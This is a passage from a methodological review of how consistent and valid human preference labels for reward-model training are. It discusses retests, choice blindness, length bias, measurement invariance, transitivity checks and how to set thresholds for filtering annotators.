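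A handful of catch items identifies only the least attentive annotators. An annotator who stops reading on a fifth of items and guesses between the two responses would answer 90% of catch items correctly, giving them an 81% chance of passing two and a 35% chance of passing ten. Passing also shows only that someone can recognise an obvious failure, not that they have a view on whether a political answer is balanced.

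### Whether inattention explains everything

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain all inconsistent answers, because inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. They add that inconsistency depends on wording and content, which general carelessness wouldn't predict. If carelessness were the only cause, developers could write clearer instructions, remove people who fail catch items and train on the rest, without needing to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

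Their evidence supports this only in part. They don't split their PRISM or PluriHarms results by attention check, so readers can't see how much inconsistency remains among the participants who passed. The link with content is also weak evidence, partly because they used content to classify the answers. People may also read a greeting less carefully than a question about slavery, so inattention could itself vary with content. Skimming could produce wording effects too, if people notice "ignoring alarms" in one prompt but miss a technical phrase with the same meaning in the other.

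Their PluriHarms figures count against one simple version of the objection, that participants rated prompts at random. On the pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, 5% of participants gave ratings more than 30 points apart. If a tenth of participants had rated every prompt at random, that alone would produce about 5% on each pair. The figures for the security research and nuclear reactor pairs were 22% and 24%, so random rating explains at most about a fifth of the large differences on those two pairs. Careless reading of difficult prompts could still explain more.

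Qiu and colleagues have better evidence that attentive people's ratings vary, though from a tiny sample. The annotators who did well on identical texts also repeated 24 ratings in each category after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score moved by more than one point out of five. Their inconsistencies were frequent but much smaller than when the same greeting gets 10 one time and 100 another.

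To test whether carelessness explains inconsistent preference labels, a developer could mix repeated items with catch items of similar length and subject, then compare retest agreement between people who passed every catch item and the rest. If agreement on contested topics stayed low among those who passed, carelessness would be an unlikely cause. The cause matters because shorter sessions may help a tired annotator but won't help one who has no preference about greetings.

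### The other responses on display

The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to choices among three or more responses, and the extended model can be tested. If 80 of 100 people choose poem B over poem A, B has four times A's weight. If a third poem, C, has the same weight as A, the model predicts that B will get 67% of choices and A and C will get 17% each. Whatever C's weight, B should still be chosen four times as often as A, and A's share can't rise above its original 20%.

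People don't always choose this way. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding an option can increase the share of people who choose a similar but clearly better one. C might be a clumsy poem in rhymed couplets, which makes A's neat couplets look accomplished but gives annotators little information about B's loose verse. If A's share rose to 35%, some annotators' preference between A and B would depend on what else was on the screen. Their labels would be constructed preferences, though an annotator might also learn something relevant from C, such as a fact that A got wrong.

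A developer can check whether the alternatives shown affect annotators' judgments by showing the same two responses with and without a third, or by having annotators rate one response beside a strong alternative and later beside a weak one. This matters for datasets like PRISM, where participants score up to four responses to their opening message together.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one of the two responses and kept the other. They had 51 lawyers evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. A model had written versions of each answer that were meant to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". When the lawyers compared versions in pairs, they preferred the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But the version meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of these comparisons.

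Twelve of the lawyers later rejudged 300 of their pairs. The excellent answers were unchanged, but the researchers had regenerated the weaker ones. These had been shorter than the excellent answers and were now longer by about the same number of words. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons and now won 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11 to 41). Random errors at a steady rate would have left the win rate about the same. Nobody rejudged unchanged pairs, so a shift in the lawyers' standards between sessions may have contributed to the drop.

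Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length with a simple model. Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage that excellent answers have for other reasons. Then

win rate before = 50% + Q + L
win rate after = 50% + Q − L.

Solving these gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the original advantage over 50% was associated with length. The estimate is rough, and the confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. The size of the length difference had no clear effect on the result in the original comparisons, so the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

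Whether this is a bias depends on what the extra words contained. Yang and colleagues point out that a longer legal answer may include more useful analysis, and the regenerated answers may have improved in ways other than length. If so, the lawyers were right to change their minds. Either way, a retest of the original pairs wouldn't have revealed the effect.

### What annotators believe about the model

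An annotator's judgment of what a model should do may also depend on what they think it can do. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly but worse if it drives clumsily, so two people who want the same thing may choose different roads if they disagree about how well the car drives.

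In one example, a safe action earns 0 points. A risky action leads to a second decision, which earns 10 points if the agent gets it right and loses 10 if it doesn't. An annotator who believes the agent will get it right 70% of the time expects the risky action to earn 4 points on average and should prefer it. If the agent actually gets it right only 30% of the time, the risky action loses 4 points on average, and training on this annotator's label makes the agent worse.

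To test whether beliefs affect real choices, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time and the other drove more cautiously. The final analysis included 46 people from each group.

People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was modest, since a randomly chosen person from the crash group would lean further towards caution than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The researchers analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, which is a weakness because the videos may have affected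 confidence as well as preference.

All these participants had passed the attention checks, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference. The difference does not suggest that they had no preferences either, because they knew that their answers would help to improve the car, and it is reasonable to want more caution from a car that crashes. Such answers depend on context, but the context is a fact about the model that the developer can tell annotators.

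Annotators with accurate beliefs about an agent don't always produce the best training data. Dandekar and colleagues simulated agents that sometimes moved at random, and annotators who assumed various rates of random movement. The correct assumption gave the best average result at three of the four rates. At the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, annotators who assumed it never did produced a better agent. The researchers recommend telling annotators about known limitations and showing them the current model's behaviour from time to time.

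Instructions and displays can also change how people apply the values they already have. Besides changing the question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing people the quantities used in a particular standard of judgment, and training people to apply that standard. Both moved choices towards the standard. Developers who run a retest should record what annotators knew about the model each time. An annotator who starts using the model at home in the several weeks between tests may change an answer because their opinion of the model has changed.

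### Showing people the response they rejected

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this "choice blindness". Wu adapted the experiment to preference labelling.

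Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. They saw the two responses side by side and selected the better one. On half of the trials, a new page showed one response under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify that choice. For four of the 20 pairs, this page showed the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other response, so participants had to rely on memory.

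Participants did not object in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Wu used AI models to code the answers, counting an objection only if the participant stated that the response was not the one they had chosen. Criticising the response didn't count. The models also judged which response each justification described, and Wu reports that people checked these classifications.

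| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the response was the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected response now on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that response as specific and accurate.

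Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, concludes that preference labels depend on how developers collect them and that annotators can't tell when the collection method has affected their labels. The experiment is good evidence that people will justify choices they didn't make. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a fluent explanation as proof of a genuine preference, but the experiment doesn't show that the original choices reflected no preference.

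People who fail to notice a swap may still have had a real preference and a reason for their choice, because noticing requires remembering which text they chose. The responses were unfamiliar and often short, and Wu's selection rule allowed pairs that differed in little more than a tenth of their characters. Wu's tests of AI judges also suggest that noticing a swap depends on having a record to consult. When Wu falsely told DeepSeek-R1 that it had chosen the other response, the model accepted this 1.5% of the time if its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time if only its choice was.

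Participants may also have trusted the page. If a website tells paid workers what they selected, some will assume they clicked on the wrong response, and others will notice the error but prefer not to make trouble. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected to the manipulation described it. Wu replies that silent awareness makes no difference to developers, because someone who doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label. That would be true if labelling platforms swapped people's answers, but they normally record the first click, and this experiment doesn't show that the first click was wrong.

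The justifications suggest that many first choices had some basis. In 111 undetected swaps, the justification clearly matched one response, and in 69 of these it matched the response the participant had originally chosen. These participants seem to have remembered what they liked about that response while looking at a different one.

Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would agree 50% of the time. This is better evidence of weak preferences, though it could partly reflect differences in taste. A more direct test would show participants the original pairs again later, without any deception, and check whether those who missed a swap were also less likely to repeat their choice. Wu lists retest stability as future work.

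The check would be almost useless as a routine filter. Keeping only people who objected at least once would have removed 78% of Wu's participants, most of whom, as far as anyone can tell, failed to object because of poor memory or politeness. Many professional platforms keep both responses on the screen, so a developer would have to change the interface to hide the swap. The check also requires deceiving workers and telling them afterwards, which would give them good reason to distrust what they are shown next. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swap carried the new preference into later choices, so running the check during labelling could alter later labels.

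## When consistent answers measure the wrong thing

A user tells a chatbot that their dog has died. One response offers sympathy, and the other explains how to arrange a cremation. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the cremation advice, picks it again a month later, and still picks it when the responses swap sides. The annotator passes both checks, and so would someone who always picks the longer response. But the labels are misleading if the developer wanted "helpful" to include comfort.

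Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what they meant it to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that their consistency checks test only reliability. Harvey and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity means that the instructions cover the whole concept, including comfort if the developer cares about it. Convergent validity means that the labels agree with other sound measures of the same thing, and predictive validity means that they predict related outcomes. Discriminant validity means that the labels don't depend on irrelevant things, which might include length. None of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed reported checking discriminant validity.

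### What steady choices depend on

A developer can look for features that winning responses have in common. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven preference datasets without choosing the features in advance. They trained a small neural network to break down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each one. Then they estimated how much each feature changed a response's predicted win rate at a fixed length. On LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31.

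Someone still has to decide whether a feature of a response should matter. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators may have had good reasons for their choices and might well repeat them, but a reward model could still learn that people dislike sustainability.

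The same method can estimate the preferences of individual annotators who have labelled enough pairs. Community Alignment's annotators generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer could use such estimates to find annotators who choose almost entirely by format or length.

### One question, two meanings

A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group of people who answer it. "Which response is more helpful?" does not have it if engineers take "helpful" to mean informative and nurses take it to mean supportive. Their labels would differ even if they valued information and support equally. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a real difference in values may justify a personalised model, but if people understand the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

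Researchers who design school exams look for such problems by testing for differential item functioning. They compare pupils from different groups who have the same overall ability, and look for questions that one group still finds harder. A developer could similarly match annotators on how generous they are, measured by how many other responses they call helpful.

In the invented example below, 100 engineers and 100 nurses judge a recipe and a condolence message. Annotators count as "generous" if they called at least half of 20 other responses helpful, and "strict" otherwise.

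| Response | Annotators | Engineers who called it helpful | Nurses who called it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Generous | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Recipe | Strict | 5 of 20 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Recipe | All | 65% | 35% |
| Condolence message | Generous | 40 of 80 (50%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Condolence message | Strict | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Condolence message | All | 42% | 42% |

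The totals are misleading for both responses. Engineers rate the recipe higher overall only because more of them are generous, and there is no gap between equally generous engineers and nurses. Nurses are much more likely than equally generous engineers to call the condolence message helpful, even though the totals for the two professions are similar. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a standard summary that combines the generous and strict rows, puts the nurses' odds of calling the message helpful at six times the engineers'.

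This doesn't prove that the nurses understand the question differently. They may understand it as the engineers do but care more about sympathy. The matching is also unreliable if the two professions mean different things by "helpful" throughout, because then their scores on the other 20 responses aren't comparable either. The analysis can detect a response that is unusual compared with the rest, but it can miss a difference that affects all of them equally.

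This analysis also needs data that few preference datasets have: individual labels, information about each annotator's background, and many items that members of both groups have judged. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same response. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated all 150 prompts, but that is still a small sample. If a developer split them into two equal groups and reduced their ratings to "harmful" or "not harmful", the margin of error on a single prompt could be as large as 20 percentage points. Testing all 150 prompts at the usual 5% significance level would also produce seven or eight false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues reserve this analysis for the most thorough version of their checks, which adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation.

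### Separating the rater from the question

A statistical model can make better use of data in which different people rate different items. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a method that grew out of the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Their data come from a collection of 50,070 social media comments, about which 11,143 people answered ten questions, such as whether a comment insulted or dehumanised its target. More than 200 people rated each of 70 core comments, which formed the basis of the scale. The model is

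log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k),

where P(k) is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, and a higher k means a more hateful rating. The hatefulness of the comment is θ, the difficulty of the question is δ, and the rater's own threshold for calling something hateful is α. The last term, τ(k), is the additional difficulty of moving up to answer k from the one below. If θ is 2, δ is 1, α is 0.5 and τ(k) is 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the rater chooses the higher of the two answers 62% of the time. For a rater whose α is 1.5, this falls to 38%.

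Because the terms add up, the model assumes that a rater with a high threshold has it on every question. If a rater or group needs an extra term for one question, that question isn't working the same way for everyone.

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the ten questions about 5,990 of the comments. A scale built from the models' answers ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.916). But the models had a much higher threshold than people for labelling a comment as dehumanising its target or as calling for violence or genocide. An AI judge can therefore rank comments much as people do and still use the label "dehumanising" differently.

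The models also agreed well with one another on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But they did not use its five answers as an ordered scale, because the thresholds for successive answers did not rise steadily with the hatefulness of the comments. Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this problem.

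### Asking annotators what they meant

Interviews can help explain a difference between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria and reach their judgments. An interviewer might ask the engineers and nurses to define "helpful" in their own words, then explain how they chose their labels for the condolence message.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria, well below the 0.40 that researchers typically consider the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described approaches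 that put safety, engagement with the patient or cultural context first.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, not because of measurement error. The ratings partly support this, since the psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. But a psychiatrist who marks harshly would also differ from the others in a consistent direction, and with only three raters, it is hard to separate philosophy from harshness.

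Interviewees may also give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with their choices, as many participants did in Wu's experiment with swapped responses. A stronger test would use each psychiatrist's stated approach to predict their ratings of new responses. For example, a psychiatrist who puts safety first should give a lower rating to a warm reply that leaves out a crisis line, even if they usually rate generously.

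Written reasons do contain some information. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment where annotators had explained their choices, and had a language model compare each explanation with the four main features that distinguished the responses. The explanation matched at least one of these features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from those that didn't apply to the pair. A match shows that the annotator mentioned a real difference between the responses, but not that it decided the choice.

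### Answers that should fit together

Developers can also check whether an annotator's answers to different items are coherent. Someone who thinks chatbots should never take sides in politics should mark down both a response that endorses a tax cut and one that endorses a tax rise. Ghafouri and colleagues call this cross-item consistency, and note that people can lack it even if they give the same answer each time they see the same item.

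Their formula for it is a correlation between one annotator's answers to pairs of items on the same subject. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because if the calculation includes every pair of n items in both orders, the result is always −1/(n − 1), or −0.11 for ten items, unless the answers are all identical, when the correlation is undefined. A developer could instead use many annotators' answers to find out which ones usually go together, then look for individuals who depart from the pattern, though those individuals may just have unusual opinions.

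A simpler test for pairwise choices is transitivity, which means that an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes this test as a cheaper substitute for a retest, because annotators don't have to come back and judge the same pairs again. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

Random answers are often transitive. Comparing three responses in pairs can produce eight outcomes, and only two are circular, so someone who clicks at random passes the test 75% of the time. Amidei therefore considers the test unsuitable unless annotators can declare ties. With ties there are 27 possible outcomes, of which 13 are transitive, so the chance of passing falls to 48% if random annotators choose a tie a third of the time. If they choose ties only 18% of the time, the share of ties in *Memory-Aware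 Reward Modeling*, they pass about 60% of the time.

The transitivity test can still work without ties, but it takes more data. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing someone who clicks at random, and at least an 80% chance of passing someone with firm preferences who slips 10% of the time. Retesting 13 pairs would be enough, with a pass mark of 10 matches. A transitivity test would need 34 sets of three responses, or 102 comparisons, allowing at most four circles. It therefore saves money only if the developer was going to collect nearly all of those comparisons anyway. The transitivity test is also useless when annotators score or rank the responses, because scores and rankings can't form a circle.

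Amidei warns that the test is less appropriate for broad criteria such as overall quality, since annotators may reasonably consider different things in each comparison. Someone might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity. Many preference tasks ask for this kind of overall judgment. An annotator who always picks the longer response, however, will never produce a circle like this, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A must be longer than C.

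### The inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure for PluriHarms, in which nobody rated the same prompt twice. They used

inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / average variance of random groups of that annotator's ratings.

Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the classifications on which all three agreed. They calculated a ratio for each annotator on each theme where that person had rated at least five prompts. They made the random groups the same size as the theme. They interpret a ratio far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, one near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and one far above 1 as pronounced instability.

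This interpretation assumes that prompts on the same theme deserve similar ratings. But one privacy prompt might be mild, about how schools store grades, and another severe, about how to find a stranger's home address. (The real measure needs five prompts, but two are enough to show the problem.) An annotator who rates them 10 and 90 has a variance of 3,200, while one who rates both 80 has a variance of 0. If random pairs of each person's ratings have an average variance of 900, their ratios are 3.6 and 0. The measure makes the first annotator look unstable and the second perfectly consistent, although the first may have read the prompts more carefully.

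Dividing by the random groups' variance corrects for how much of the scale each person uses, but not for how much the prompts in a theme differ. Someone who looks only at the topic and rates every privacy prompt 40 and every self-harm prompt 90 will have a ratio of 0 on both themes. If a theme's prompts are as varied as the whole dataset, a careful annotator's ratio will be close to 1, like that of someone who answers at random. This is a particular problem for PluriHarms, whose prompts deliberately cover a wide range of harm.

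Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators. The annotators' personal characteristics explained very little. Of the remaining variance, differences between themes accounted for about half and differences between annotators for about a tenth. Some themes may involve less settled opinions than others, but the same pattern would appear if some themes contained more varied prompts.

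A better measure would first subtract the average rating other people gave each prompt. If others rated the two privacy prompts 15 and 85 on average, the first annotator would be 5 points below average on one and 5 points above on the other. The second would be 65 points above average on one and 5 below on the other, so their differences from the average would vary far more. However, this measure would also make people with unusual but sincere views look inconsistent. Comparing only prompts of similar severity would avoid the problem, but a theme may not contain enough of them. The choice of measure matters for filtering because annotators with low ratios also tend to give higher harm ratings.

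### Subjective or ambiguous?

A developer can try to classify the items instead of scoring the annotators. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a "reliability-stability matrix", which combines agreement between annotators with each annotator's consistency with their own earlier answers. The table gives their interpretation of each combination and the share of items that fell into it in their experiment with 16 annotators and four tasks.

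| | Annotators disagree with one another | Annotators agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **They repeat their own answers** | Subjective item (14.5%) | Straightforward item (40.0%) |
| **They change their own answers** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labelling (36.5%) | Systematic errors or a shift in values (9.0%) |

This would be useful if it worked, because a developer could keep the disagreements on subjective items and rewrite or drop ambiguous items. Abercrombie and colleagues tested it by having two postdoctoral researchers label each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, then checking whether the three groups differed in the two kinds of agreement. They found no significant difference (p = 0.26) and say the experiment failed to validate their theory.

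The experts agreed little on the categories. Their agreement after correcting for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offence, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. They settled disagreements by discussion with a third researcher, but labels this uncertain are a poor standard to test against. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the matrix.

The measurements were also imprecise. With 16 annotators, an item's self-agreement has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so many items could be in the wrong cell by chance. Sampling error alone would account for roughly 45% of the variance in self-agreement between items.

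Consistent answers can hide an ambiguous instruction, and adding more annotators would not solve this. If engineers always take "helpful" to mean informative and nurses always take it to mean supportive, they will repeat their own answers and disagree with one another. The matrix would class the condolence message as subjective, although the ambiguous instruction caused the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues define ambiguity as a lack of information in the instructions, and subjectivity as dependence on the annotator's values or beliefs. Citing Abercrombie and colleagues, they recommend retests to tell the two apart. Retests can help if people interpret an unclear instruction differently each time, but not if each person keeps to one interpretation.

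### Letting annotators reject their own reasons

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for their reasons instead of inferring the cause of disagreement from patterns of agreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements for entailment, contradiction or neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same people saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without the writers' names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. This produced 7,732 judgments.

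A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it failed to approve their own explanation in the second round. In one item, annotators read that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and judged whether they could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gave a price in cents, but later rejected that explanation. The label therefore counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

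Annotators approved 1,712 of their own explanations (89%). The number of different labels, counted per item, fell from 878 to 749, so 129 labels (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that annotators identified 188 of the 500 items as errors. But 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items, so the 188 are probably items with at least one rejected explanation.

Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators approved raised it to 0.69, but part of that increase was inevitable because this step drops unpopular labels. After annotators had removed their own errors, items still averaged 1.5 labels each, so a good deal of disagreement remained that annotators were willing to defend.

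The second round isn't a retest, because annotators also saw other people's reasons, which may have changed their minds. The method also takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to about 20 minutes per item across all annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried it only on English entailment items, where annotators can usually appeal to the text.

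Preferences have no correct answer, so a developer would have to change the second round. Annotators should first choose again without seeing any explanations, because someone else's reason might create a preference they didn't have. The developer could then show them their original reason and ask whether they had misread something, applied the wrong criterion or changed their mind. Misreading something or using a criterion that the instructions rule out is an error, but changing one's mind is not. To catch people who approve everything, the developer could mix in a few explanations that don't fit the choice.

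Other annotators could still help, as long as they didn't vote on matters of taste. Suppose someone chose the cremation advice "because it gives practical steps". Their colleagues can check whether the advice does, and say whether they think the instructions allow practical steps to outweigh comfort. If they are evenly divided about the instructions, the developer should rewrite them before deciding whether anyone's label is wrong.

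## Turning test results into a filter

A developer who has run these checks has scores for some annotators and second answers to some items. To train a reward model, the developer still has to decide whether to keep every label, give it less weight, collect it again or leave it out.

### Three levels of testing

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of testing. The lightest is for routine labelling, and the heaviest is for datasets that many developers will use or that will train large models.

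| Level | What annotators do | Spacing | Listed extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Judge 5–8% of items twice | At least 20 other items in between, preferably in another session | 5–10% |
| Targeted | Judge 5% of items twice, and judge 10–15% of items in one of two wordings | The same, with a delay if one person judges both wordings | 15–25% |
| Research | Judge 20–30% of items twice and both wordings of 10–15%, in varied order; some also give interviews | One to two weeks for the retest, and days between wordings | 50% or more |

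In the earlier cost example, with five annotators and 10,000 labels, repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250.

Ghafouri and colleagues list the targeted level at 15–25% but estimate its cost at only 7–10%. The lower figure covers the 500 repeats, writing second wordings, and 200 more labels from people who judge both wordings. Those 200 labels would be enough for only one of the five annotators. If all five judged both wordings of 10–15% of their items and repeated 5–8%, the extra labels would come to 15–23%, close to the listed range. A developer who wants a rewording score for every annotator should therefore budget for 15–25%.

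The lower figure also leaves out the labels needed to compare annotators. In the example, each item goes to only one annotator, so asking someone else about a second wording uses a label that could have gone to a new item.

The developer also has to consider how many annotators share the 500 repeats. Five annotators would repeat 100 items each, but 25 would repeat only 20 each, which makes individual scores much less precise.

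### Scoring annotators and items

An annotator may have separate scores for the retest, the rewording check and the order check. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest combining them by taking the average, taking the lowest, or applying the checks in sequence, starting with the retest.

Averaging an annotator's scores on the three checks can miss someone who always clicks on the left-hand response. This person scores 100% on the retest, 100% on rewording and 0% on order, for an average of 67%, which is not far below an ordinary annotator's. Filtering on the lowest score would catch them, but it can also exclude annotators who were just unlucky. If an annotator gives matching answers 75% of the time on all three checks, and each check has 20 items, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of their scores will be 60% or lower.

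A sequence of checks has the same drawback if annotators have to pass every one, but the developer at least knows which check someone failed. It also makes sense to start with the retest, because a rewording score is hard to interpret until the developer knows how often the annotator's answers change when the wording stays the same.

The score for an item is the share of annotators who answer it the same way both times. If each annotator repeats a different random set of items, as in the lightweight level, most repeated items will have a second answer from only one person, so their scores can only be 0% or 100%. If all 25 annotators instead repeat the same 20 items, each of those items gets a score with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but the developer learns nothing directly about the other items. Grouping similar items is a compromise between these designs.

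### Setting a threshold

When annotators give ratings, the developer has to decide how far apart two ratings must be to count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues offer three methods.

The developer can measure ordinary variation by having annotators rate obvious cases twice, then set the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference between the two ratings. If that average is 6 points and the standard deviation is 5, the threshold is between 13.5 and 16 points. This threshold is probably too strict for contested items, because ratings of obvious cases tend to be near the ends of the scale, where they have less room to vary.

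A developer without such data can use rules of thumb. On a five-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a difference of at most one point as consistent, two as marginal, and three or more as inconsistent. This is lenient, since two answers chosen uniformly at random would count as consistent 52% of the time and as inconsistent only 24%.

Or, as mentioned earlier, the developer can use the smallest difference that would change the training signal.

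These methods classify pairs of answers, so the developer still needs a pass mark for annotators, and there may be no natural place to set it. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' average inconsistency ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators. In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, James (2026) cites critics who consider fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks. James also recommends reporting a confidence interval with each score, and these intervals can be very wide for individual annotators.

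### What 20 repeats can show

With 20 repeats, an annotator's score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If they match on 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%, so they could be guessing or could be an ordinary annotator.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a model in which annotators either guess or give each label their full attention. In an adapted version of this model, suppose that 10 of 100 annotators guess on everything and the other 90 repeat 75% of their choices. With the earlier pass mark of 13 matches out of 20, about nine people from each group would fail, so about half of the rejected annotators would not be guessers. If only 2 of the 100 were guessing, about 85% of the rejections would be mistakes.

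Under the same assumptions, with one annotator in ten guessing, we can calculate how likely someone with a particular score is to be a guesser:

| Matches out of 20 | Probability that the annotator is guessing |
|---|---|
| 8 | 95% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 11 | 40% |
| 12 | 18% |
| 13 | 7% |

The pass mark of 13 therefore rejects people with 12 matches who are probably not guessing. The developer could instead retest the 18 or so people who fail, using another 20 repeats each, and reject only those who fail again. This would remove seven or eight of the ten guessers and, on average, one of the other 90 annotators. It would take about 360 more labels, or $180, whereas retesting all 100 annotators would take 2,000 labels.

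Asking each person to repeat more comparisons also makes the filter more accurate. With 100 repeats per person, rejecting everyone who matches their original choice 62 times or fewer removes more than 99% of guessers and about 0.3% of the people who repeat their choices 75% of the time.

### Moving scores towards the average

Real annotators may not divide into guessers and everyone else. The 16 people in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment had similar scores, with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of about √(4.3² − 3.1²), or 3 points, for the real differences between annotators.

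When real differences are this small, an extreme score is mostly luck. Statisticians correct for this by "shrinking" each score towards the group mean:

estimate = mean + B × (score − mean), where B = real variance / (real variance + sampling variance).

With 200 repeats, B is about 0.48, so the lowest score in the experiment, 67.5%, becomes 71%. With 20 repeats, B is about 0.09, so someone who matches on 12 of 20 has an estimated long-run agreement of 73%, and someone who matches on 17 has 75%. A developer with annotators like these has no good reason to reject the first person and keep the second.

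Sixteen people are too few to measure the real spread well, and it could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to about 6. Shrinking also assumes that annotators cluster around the mean, so it would protect a real guesser by raising their score. Someone with 8 matches out of 20 would get an estimate of 71%. A sensible order is to look for guessers first, retest anyone suspected of guessing, and then shrink the scores of those who remain.

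### Labels without a second answer

After a lightweight retest, about 95% of the labels still have no second answer. The developer has to predict how stable these labels are from the few that annotators repeated.

The simplest method is to apply each annotator's score to all of their labels. This works for someone who guesses at everything, but in Abercrombie and colleagues' data, self-agreement varied far more between items than between annotators. Its standard deviation across items was 16.3 percentage points. Removing the sampling error leaves about 12 points, which is four times the real spread between annotators.

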